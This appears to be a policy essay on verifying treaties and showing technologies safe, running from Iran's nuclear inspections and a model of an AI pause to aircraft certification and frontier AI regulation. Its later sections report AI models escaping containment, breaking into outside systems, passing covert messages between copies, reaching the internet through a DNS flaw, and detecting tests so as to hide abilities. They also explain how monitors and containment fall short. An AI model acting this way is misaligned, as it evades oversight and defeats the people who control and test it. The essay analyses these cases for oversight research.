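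The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave other countries more time to respond to a violation. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, in return for relief from sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months. President Trump left the deal in May 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to its main limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019 and started enriching to 60% in 2021.

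Inspectors were also losing access. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the rule that it must declare a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors have had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since then.

The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% by June 2025. This stockpile contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms that the agency defines as a significant quantity, and needed little further enrichment for use in a weapon.

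On June 12, 2025, the IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several sites. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). *IAEA says Iran not complying with nuclear obligations* (Jones, 2025) reports that this was the first such finding in almost two decades. The board called on Iran to remedy the breach urgently.

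That same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the inspectors never went, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The dispute had lasted more than twenty years, but Iran had about a day to comply with the board's new demand before the bombing began. The United States bombed three sites on June 22.

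### What force did to the inspectors' knowledge

| | Before the bombing | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 60% | 440.9 kg, nearly all of it verified | Amount and location unknown |
| Enrichment plants known to be operating | Three, under inspection | Destroyed or badly damaged, with no visits |
| New plant at Isfahan | Declared, with an inspection due | Exact location and contents unknown |
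| Stock of centrifuges | Unknown since 2021 | Still unknown |

The bombing greatly reduced Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium but did much less to the uranium Iran already had. By early 2026 the agency and Western governments believed that most of the uranium enriched to 60% was intact, according to ThePrint, and much of it had been in tunnels at Isfahan. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but by November nobody had checked it for 17 months. The bombing may have increased other countries' control over Iran's programme, but it greatly reduced their assurance about it.

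Attempts to restore access failed repeatedly. The agency withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons by the end of June 2025, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. An agreement signed in Cairo in September set out how inspections could resume. Iran formally ended the agreement on November 20, the day the board adopted another resolution. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026. In June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war, and the agency's head said inspections would go ahead, as reported in Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The fighting resumed within weeks.

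In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle kept inspectors away, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The IAEA maintains that Iran may not suspend safeguards under any circumstances.

Iran blames the attackers. Its ambassador, Najafi (2026), argues in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that international law excuses a state from a duty that unforeseen events have made impossible, and points out that the agency stopped inspecting first. Iran also says it has no guarantee that the United States, which sits on the agency's board, would not use inspection reports to choose targets. It cites an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme.

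Iran is right that the June 2025 attacks were the immediate cause of the suspension of inspections, which the agency's head called inevitable (IAEA, 2025). Iran's fear for its secrets is also reasonable, since revealing where the Isfahan plant is could get it bombed. But damage and danger at the bombed sites don't fully explain the lack of inspections. The agency lists 13 declared facilities that the attacks left untouched, yet its reports of June and November 2026 record visits only to the Bushehr power station. On November 29, Iran's nuclear chief also ruled out inspections of attacked or threatened sites as long as the agency refuses to condemn the strikes, a political condition that Iran could drop (PressTV, *Iran’s nuclear chief*, 2026).

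Najafi also stresses that the agency has never reported the diversion of "even one gram" of material. That may be true, but inspectors can't rule out the diversion of material they can't see.

### A model of a pause in AI development

Others had years to respond to Russia and Iran, but they might have only months to respond to a violation of an agreement to pause frontier AI. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a mathematical model to examine how long such a pause could last.

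In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Either could secretly resume capability work. Each country values survival at 1. Sole control of advanced AI adds 4, and an equal share adds 2. A catastrophe would destroy all of this value. Its probability is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Development subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

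| What a country does | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Advances while the other pauses | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Pauses along with the other | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Races against the other | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pauses while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, no matter what the other does. Both therefore advance and get a payoff of 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

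Suppose monitors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* findings a month, and the other country has *w* months to respond. The chance that the cheater escapes is e^(−*mw*). A cheater who escapes gets 3.2. If monitors catch the cheater in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because racing is better than waiting while the other advances, which pays only 0.6. Cheating doesn't pay if

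2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−*mw*) + 1.0(1 − e^(−*mw*)).

This simplifies to *mw* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. At the start of the pause, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up, because about four-fifths of its early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it gains less from them as the gap closes. Monitoring must therefore produce at least 0.383/12, or about 0.032, findings a month.

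Monitoring also reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*, where *m* is the monthly rate of findings. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, so each country would rather race if *m* exceeded 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

The gap between 0.032 and 0.056 is wide at first. But computing power doubles every six months even while both countries keep their promise, so a follower that waits to cheat needs less time to catch up.

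| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter it | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Deterrence becomes too expensive at month 18.9, when the time the follower needs to catch up falls below 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. The leader is still as far ahead as on the first day, but both countries would now rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

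### Deterring a violation and stopping one

In this model, a low rate of detection is enough to deter cheating. At 0.032 findings a month, the average wait for a finding is 31 months, and monitors have only a 32% chance of catching a secret programme in time. A government that weighs the outcomes as the model assumes still has no reason to cheat, but one that cheats anyway has about a 68% chance of success.

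A government might cheat because it wants control more than its rival assumed. If it values sole control at 6 instead of 4, the same formulas give 3.4 for pausing together, 4.8 for a successful breakout and 1.6 for racing. With a 68% chance of escaping, cheating is worth about 3.8, more than the 3.4 from pausing, so this government cheats. Its rival would have needed about 0.048 findings a month to deter it, but can't see how much the government values sole control.

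Monitors need a much higher rate of findings to be fairly sure of stopping a breakout, whatever the other government wants. Holding a breakout's chance of success to 5% takes ln(20)/12, or 0.25, findings a month, which is more than four times the rate the parties would pay for. Monitoring would have to become about 78% cheaper before they would buy that much even on the first day. An agreement can therefore be worthwhile for both countries without giving either one good reason to be confident that it would catch a determined cheater.

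### How much depends on the inputs

All of these numbers are illustrative. Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and takes several other inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Month 18.9 is not a forecast for any real treaty. The model is more useful for comparing changes:

| Change | Last month in which a pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
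| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months instead of none | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

Shared safety research makes the pause itself safer. In the example, it cuts the chance of catastrophe during cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. This raises the payoff from pausing together to 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and each country will pay for more monitoring.

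The last row is worrying for the United States and China, whose programmes may be closer together than those in the main example. A follower that is six months behind but has equal computing power needs only 4.4 months to catch up. Whether a pause could start at all would then depend on cheaper monitoring.

The threat to restart also loses its credibility if a race is too dangerous. The main example assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, but the scenario behind the model implies 80% if the race starts immediately. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring would deter one. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research has reduced the danger enough, and the pause then holds only until month 10.4.

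The model pessimistically treats the follower's overtaking of the paused leader as decisive, although in the main calibration the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first if it restarted on schedule after three years. But the model is optimistic about the work that follows detection. Every finding in it is true and public, so nobody spends time interpreting the finding or persuading others. At the baseline cost, governments would have only about five months for everything between a finding and a restart, and after a year of the pause they would have less than two. The United States took about six years after the first 9M729 tests to make a public accusation. The model also leaves out the military secrets that monitoring might expose.

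### Agreeing on responses in advance

Governments can save time by deciding how to respond to a violation before one occurs. In the model, cutting the delay before a restart from two months to none lengthens the pause by eight months. In 1946, Baruch wanted penalties fixed in advance for the same reason.

The 2015 Iran deal included a modern version, known as snapback. If a participant complained that another was seriously failing to meet its commitments, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so force the sanctions to return, but none could use its veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and under its terms the sanctions returned the following month.

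Snapback largely solved the problem of getting the Security Council to decide, but it didn't ensure a prompt response or enforcement. Britain, France and Germany waited about six years after Iran first exceeded the nuclear deal's limits before using it. When the United States tried to use it in 2020, most Council members said it had no right to because it had left the deal. Russia and China reject the sanctions that returned in 2025 and may not enforce them, since snapback can override their votes but can't make them act.

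Under the draft AI treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, members would normally respond to a violation first with measures such as trade restrictions. As a last resort, they could use cyberattacks or military force to disable the hardware behind a forbidden project. Listing these responses in advance gives a violator fair warning, but each member would still have to judge whether the evidence was good enough.

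Removing that judgement would create a different danger, which is that a false alarm could start a race. Suppose monitors make one independent check a month, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If every alarm automatically ended the pause, the two countries would have nearly an even chance of starting a race by mistake within a year.

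Automatic responses to a suspected violation should impose little burden and be easy to reverse. If a thousand registered chips go missing, for example, inspectors could get access to the site within three days, and the owner could have to switch off the cluster until it accounts for them. Refusing access would itself count as a violation, and named officials would have to decide how to respond by a fixed deadline. The parties should also rehearse this process, because secret evidence delayed the American case against Russia for years. They could agree beforehand which data to show to allies and to the accused.

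### Deterrence by sabotage

Other proposals rely on threats instead of a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If one country seems about to gain decisive power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. Since every country would expect this, none would gain by trying. The paper argues that the great powers are already close to this situation and should make the threat clearer and more stable.

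The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney reply that sabotage lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence fairly stable. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a government may not know how far a rival's AI project has progressed or when to strike it. A cyberattack may also delay the project only briefly. The government could start a war over an ordinary training run if it acts early, or act too late if it waits for certainty.

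A defender of the idea can answer that deterrence doesn't need certain success. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of being caught was enough to deter. But a failed cyberattack alerts the target, which can then hide its next project. An attack also has to come before training ends, because the developer can quickly copy the finished model to another country.

Iran's case suggests that attacks can also make a country's programme harder to inspect. Bombing destroyed large plants, but it left the most dangerous material unaccounted for and gave Iran a reason to keep inspectors out. A country that expects attacks on its data centres has the same reason to hide them, so threats of sabotage could undermine the declarations that an AI agreement depends on.

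India and Pakistan found a partial remedy in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of those sites every January since 1992. An AI agreement could similarly protect declared data centres for as long as their owners let inspectors in, while giving undeclared ones no protection. Declaring a site would then make it safer, whereas a newly declared plant in Iran had no such protection.

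## Showing that a permitted technology is safe

A country or company can follow every rule and still build something that kills people, so someone also has to show that what the rules permit is safe. For aircraft, reactors and most other dangerous technologies, the company that wants a licence supplies evidence of safety to a national regulator. The regulator judges the evidence, attaches conditions to the licence, and can withdraw it later.

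Regulators ask for evidence in three main forms:

- **Prescribed requirements** state what to build or which test to pass. American rules, for example, require that everyone can leave a full airliner within 90 seconds with half of its exits blocked.
- **Numerical risk targets** state how rarely a given harm may happen and leave the design to the applicant. A failure that would destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.
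- **Safety cases** are structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define them. The applicant lists the hazards, explains how it controls each one, and gives the evidence. Britain began to require them for offshore oil and gas platforms in the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

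A prescribed requirement can be simple to check, as when an inspector times a 90-second evacuation with a stopwatch, but it covers only the dangers its writers knew about. A risk target applies to any design, but somebody has to show that the design meets it. A safety case can deal with a technology too new for detailed rules, but the party that writes it wants the licence.

### The limits of testing

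*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), showed why engineers can't prove that a system meets the billion-hour target by running it and waiting.

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−λ*t*). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, engineers need a run so long that a system failing at that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of completing it:

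e^(−λ*t*) ≤ 0.05, so *t* ≥ ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ.

For a rate of one in a billion hours, the test time *t* is about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years.

| Failure rate to prove | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one system | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

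A single failure during the test raises the required test time to about 4.7 billion hours. If engineers then change the software to remove the fault, they have a new system and must start counting hours from zero.

Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. Reliability growth models predict reliability from how the gaps between failures lengthen as engineers remove faults, but they also require too much testing. The other approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of each version's failures also affect the other, they will fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. In a 1980s experiment, students at two American universities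 wrote 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, reached the same limit from another direction. In a look back at their work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that the billion-hour requirement prompted it. The original paper, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asks what a failure-free run should lead someone to expect. For an observer who starts with almost no opinion about a system's reliability, *t*₀ hours without failure give a chance of

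*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

that the system will survive the next *t* hours. After 10,000 perfect hours, the next 10,000 are therefore an even bet, and a billion more have a chance of about 0.001%. Anyone who is confident of the billion-hour figure after such a test was already confident of it beforehand.

Regulators have approved systems whose software they could not fully verify. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner to depend on flight-critical digital controls. *Design for Validation*, a paper on designing systems that engineers can rigorously check, quotes the head of avionics at Britain's aviation regulator admitting that the regulator could not fully verify the aircraft's software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, an international safety standard highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, although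 another part of the standard recognises that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

### How airliners became reliable anyway

Airliners are extraordinarily reliable, although nobody could have established this before they flew. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer argues that people learned this from aircraft in service. Thousands of similar aircraft fly for decades, investigators study each crash and many lesser faults, and manufacturers change so little between models that the old lessons still apply.

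Service experience can't prove that an aircraft meets the target either. Suppose 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year. If a particular failure never occurs in ten years, those 150 million hours support the claim that it happens at most about once in 50 million hours. The target is 20 times stricter. Experience helps mainly because it uncovers faults that no tester would have thought of. Better pilot training and air traffic control also made flying safer, so we can't tell from Downer's history exactly how much of the improvement came from stable designs.

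The theory does fit what happened when Boeing adopted a large lithium-ion battery for its 787. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, two batteries smoked within two weeks, when the whole fleet had flown less than 100,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two such events that early would have been about 1 in 20,000.

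Few new technologies meet Downer's conditions:

| Technology | Experience with similar units | Pace of design change | Learning from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Very large | Slow | Crashes are visible and limited, and investigators publish what they find |
| Nuclear reactors | About 400 in operation, of many designs | Slow | A single accident can contaminate a region |
| Driverless cars | Growing quickly | Frequent software updates | Crashes are visible and limited |
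| Frontier AI | Enormous for everyday tasks | New models within months | Everyday errors are easy to study, but the worst failures may be hidden or irreversible |

Driverless cars come closest to being shown safe. If human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company's cars must drive roughly 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that they do better, and a large fleet can drive that far. Frontier AI has many users, but developers replace each model before anyone has learned much about its rare failures.

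### The Boeing 737 MAX

Gradual design changes can also mislead a regulator, because a modest change to a familiar aircraft attracts less scrutiny. The Boeing 737 first flew in 1967. The 737 MAX had larger engines, mounted farther forward, which altered its handling in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. False readings set it off repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

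Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" failure instead of a "catastrophic" one, because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds. The target for major failures is about one per 100,000 hours, which a single-sensor design could meet.

Almost all of the claimed safety therefore depended on the assumption that pilots would recover from the fault. If the sensor wrongly triggers MCAS once in 100,000 hours and crews fail to recover once in 10,000 such events, MCAS causes one crash in a billion hours, which meets the strictest target. As far as investigators know, crews faced the fault on three flights and lost control on two. At that rate, the same sensor would cause a crash about every 150,000 hours. Three flights are too few to give a precise rate, but they are enough to show that the assumption was wrong.

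Several official inquiries traced how this happened:

- Indonesia's accident investigators found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were wrong, that the reliance on one sensor made MCAS vulnerable, and that the flight manuals didn't mention it.
- The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to MCAS alone, without the burst of other alarms that a faulty sensor also sets off.
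- A panel of experts from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign regulators found that the documents Boeing submitted had not evaluated MCAS as a complete function, and that the FAA's staff knew too little about it.
- A US House of Representatives committee reported that one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, with a result the pilot called catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA.

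The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. It had good reason to delegate, since a regulator can rarely employ as many specialists as the industry does, and American aviation became much safer while the FAA used this practice. But it left few people outside the company able to question the four-second assumption. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months after that estimate.

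The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to give the FAA more information about safety-critical systems and tightened the agency's supervision of the delegated employees. More disclosure would have helped in this case because the contrary evidence existed inside Boeing. A regulator also needs the time and skill to find the one or two assumptions that create most of the risk and test them independently.

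### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case should expose such assumptions, because whoever writes it has to set out the whole argument. But writing the argument can replace thinking about the danger. In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the aircraft only about a year earlier.

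Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in 2009. BAE had presented its work as complete while about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified. The Ministry of Defence's project team and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, accepted the work. Everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, so they treated the task as paperwork.

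Thirty years of service in a small fleet is weak evidence of safety. If 30 aircraft each flew 500 hours a year, they would accumulate 450,000 hours in that time, which would support only a claim that such a loss happens no more than about once in 150,000 hours. The fatal design also came from modifications made over the years, including equipment for mid-air refuelling, so engineers could learn nothing about it from the early hours.

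Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents that concentrate on the main hazards, written as far as possible by the people who run the system. He also wanted to call them "risk cases", to discourage authors from starting with the conclusion. In 2010 the government created a Military Aviation Authority that was separate from the officials who buy and operate aircraft. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, goes further than Haddon-Cave, arguing that people who set out to show that a system is safe will notice the evidence that supports their conclusion, and that analysts should instead look for ways the system could cause harm.

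Defenders of safety cases reply that a written argument at least gives critics something to attack. Haddon-Cave could show exactly where the Nimrod team had gone wrong because its reasoning was on paper. Defenders also point out that detailed rules didn't prevent the 737 MAX crashes. Both points are sound, but researchers have produced little direct evidence that requiring safety cases reduces accidents. The practical lesson is to pay someone to try to refute the argument before the regulator accepts it, and to give them enough time and access to do so.

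### What AI regulators accept as evidence

The main frontier AI rules in Europe and the United States call for tests, reports and disclosure, mostly from developers whose models exceed compute thresholds. None of them requires a developer to prove to a regulator, before release, that a model is safe.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | In force, and enforceable since August 2026 | Model evaluations, including attempts to provoke failures; risk assessment; reports of serious incidents |
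| EU code of practice | Voluntary, as a way to comply with the Act | A report on each model that justifies why its risks are acceptable, usually with outside evaluation |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, risk summaries at release and reports of critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | A safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours |
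| US Executive Order 14409 | Issued in June 2026 | Government access to models for up to 30 days before release |
| Great American AI Act | Draft bill | Nothing unless Congress passes it |

The European code comes closest to requiring a safety case, since developers have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They may skip the outside evaluation if their model resembles one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator.

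Part of the AI Act rests on an assumption much like Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. The Act presents human oversight as a way to keep AI systems in check, but Manheim and Homewood point out that it doesn't clearly define oversight or offer evidence that it works. They warn that some designs include a person merely to approve decisions that a machine has already made. A regulator could test oversight, for example by planting errors and measuring how many the human supervisors catch.

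Incident reporting also has a gap. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the Act defines a serious incident with AI applications in mind, so an event that causes no physical damage may not have to be reported. The European Commission's guidelines extend the term to serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. The Commission's interpretation matters because only the Commission enforces these rules on models.

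California's law requires companies to publish their safety measures and lets the state penalise false statements and broken commitments, but no official certifies that the measures are adequate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet the California and EU laws, applies the company's risk process to models released to outsiders, but only in some cases to models used internally. Some of the worst incidents that year involved unreleased models.

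One week in June brought the executive order, OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, and a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that the Senate Commerce Committee also planned to take up frontier AI legislation. Congress had still not acted by late November, and Rubenstein (2026) argued in *The Myth of Inevitability* that the states therefore had a political opening and a moral duty to protect people themselves.

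The executive branch has acted without a statute. In June it restricted Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, as ARI recounts. Two models went offline worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). A group led by the National Security Agency now develops the tests under the executive order. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* (2026) reports that the White House intends to keep its framework secret. Secrecy may protect methods that attackers could exploit, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the government's testers found a model safe, found it dangerous and let it be released anyway, or barely examined it.

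### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

In July 2026, during a test of its hacking skills, an unreleased OpenAI research model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet. It broke into some of the company's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the fullest account. It describes how copies of the model, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, left messages as files in an internal software store. Staff began treating this as a security incident on July 5, after the store broke down.

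By late August, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had, like OpenAI, disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves), according to LawAI (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the first pause on August 18. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while staff gathered more evidence about the models' behaviour. Automated monitors now had to watch all training and testing in which capable models used tools, which took computing equal to about 20% of what they monitored. If a monitor flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30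 minutes that it was a false alarm.

In the next incident, on September 20, an agent in training found a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. Detection worked well, but the response took far longer than the 30 minutes in the August procedure. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and blocked the route in two independent places.

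During this second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It concedes that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

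OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's development and use into three stages (research, use by staff and release to the public), with a safety review before each move to the next. Training now runs without an internet connection, and OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to search for ways out of this isolation. A central "Control Room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

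The three stages depend on different arguments. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments for an AI system's safety into four types: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls are strong enough to stop it, it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. Inability is the easiest to support with tests, but the argument stops holding as models improve. OpenAI could no longer argue that its Astra model was unable to cause a catastrophe by hacking once it suspected that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it says the current state of research doesn't let it depend on alignment, the training that makes a model behave as its developers intend. When staff and customers use the model, the safety argument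 has to rely more on alignment, because the model can then reach the internet, company messages and source code.

OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on the model's written reasoning, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this text doesn't always reflect what drives the model. OpenAI told Fortune that it designs its training to make the model less likely to conceal its reasoning.

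The 35-second halt is an improvement that OpenAI can demonstrate. But even if it had existed in September, the agent would still have had about 18 minutes before anyone began to investigate, plus the time staff needed to decide. Its messages had also already been sent outside the company.

OpenAI both writes and approves these arguments. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of 2025, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. The writers and approvers are therefore less separate than Boeing and the FAA were. The pauses show that OpenAI was willing to put itself at a disadvantage, but its competitors set different thresholds for pausing. Anthropic maintained that its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*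 (2026). Without a common standard of evidence, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had safer models or applied a less strict standard.

### What independent evaluators can establish

Outside evaluators are good at showing that something is wrong. If they get a model to plan a cyberattack or ignore a safeguard, they have proved that it can. After the Hugging Face breach, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research each published their own investigation, so readers didn't have to rely on OpenAI's account alone.

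A clean result proves much less. As with aircraft software, evaluators who run *n* independent trials and see no harmful act can say with 95% confidence only that the rate of harmful acts is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean trials, the rate could still be 0.1%. At that rate, a model that people use 10 million times a day might misbehave 10,000 times a day.

Even this limit depends on the model behaving in tests as it does in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 researchers and officials contributed, reports that behaviour undermining human control has become a major practical obstacle to safety testing. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and may hide a dangerous ability or behave better than usual.

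Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, recognises a test with probability *q*, and always behaves well when it does. Evaluators then see misbehaviour at a rate of only 1% × (1 − *q*). In 3,000 trials they would find:

| Share of tests that the model recognises | Expected failures | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | Almost zero |
| 90% | 3 | 5% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | 97% |

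In the last row, evaluators would almost certainly report a rate below 0.1% for a model whose real rate is ten times higher. More trials of the same kind would help very little. Evaluators would need tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary work, or evidence from inside the model.

Tests can also miss failures because they are too short. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), when the company's staff tried a model built for long tasks, it failed in ways that pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and restored limited use. Aviation safety improves in a similar way, but the next AI model may have different faults from the last.

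Evaluators also depend on the developer for access. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will produce meaningful oversight. A developer that chooses its evaluators, limits their time and can withhold their findings can obtain a favourable report without lying. A regulator could remove much of this problem by appointing the evaluators, charging the developer for the work and publishing a summary of the results. Even an evaluator with full access faces a newer difficulty, because developers increasingly use AI to oversee their AI. The Singapore Consensus warns that people may struggle to understand or verify the resulting system.

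### Constraints that an auditor can check

If nobody can test a model thoroughly enough, a regulator can still control how the company builds and releases it. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that law can constrain frontier AI development and deployment in ways that others can verify, report on and independently audit. OpenAI's controls illustrate what an auditor might examine under such a law:

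| Constraint | How an auditor could check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Training has no internet connection | Inspect the network and hire experts to break out | Routes that nobody tried |
| Staff can halt a model within 35 seconds | Hold unannounced drills | Whether staff would give the order in time |
| Monitors cover all frontier models | Compare logs with computing records and plant violations | Behaviour that the monitors don't recognise |
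| A review precedes each new stage | Read the dated review and the objections to it | Whether its argument is right |

Auditors can answer most of these questions with ordinary evidence, which makes the proposal more practical than asking them to certify that a model is trustworthy. But an audit shows only that a company followed the constraints, so the constraints must come from a safety case that someone has tried hard to find flaws in. An incident such as the one in September should lead to a review of that case as well as a fix for the fault.

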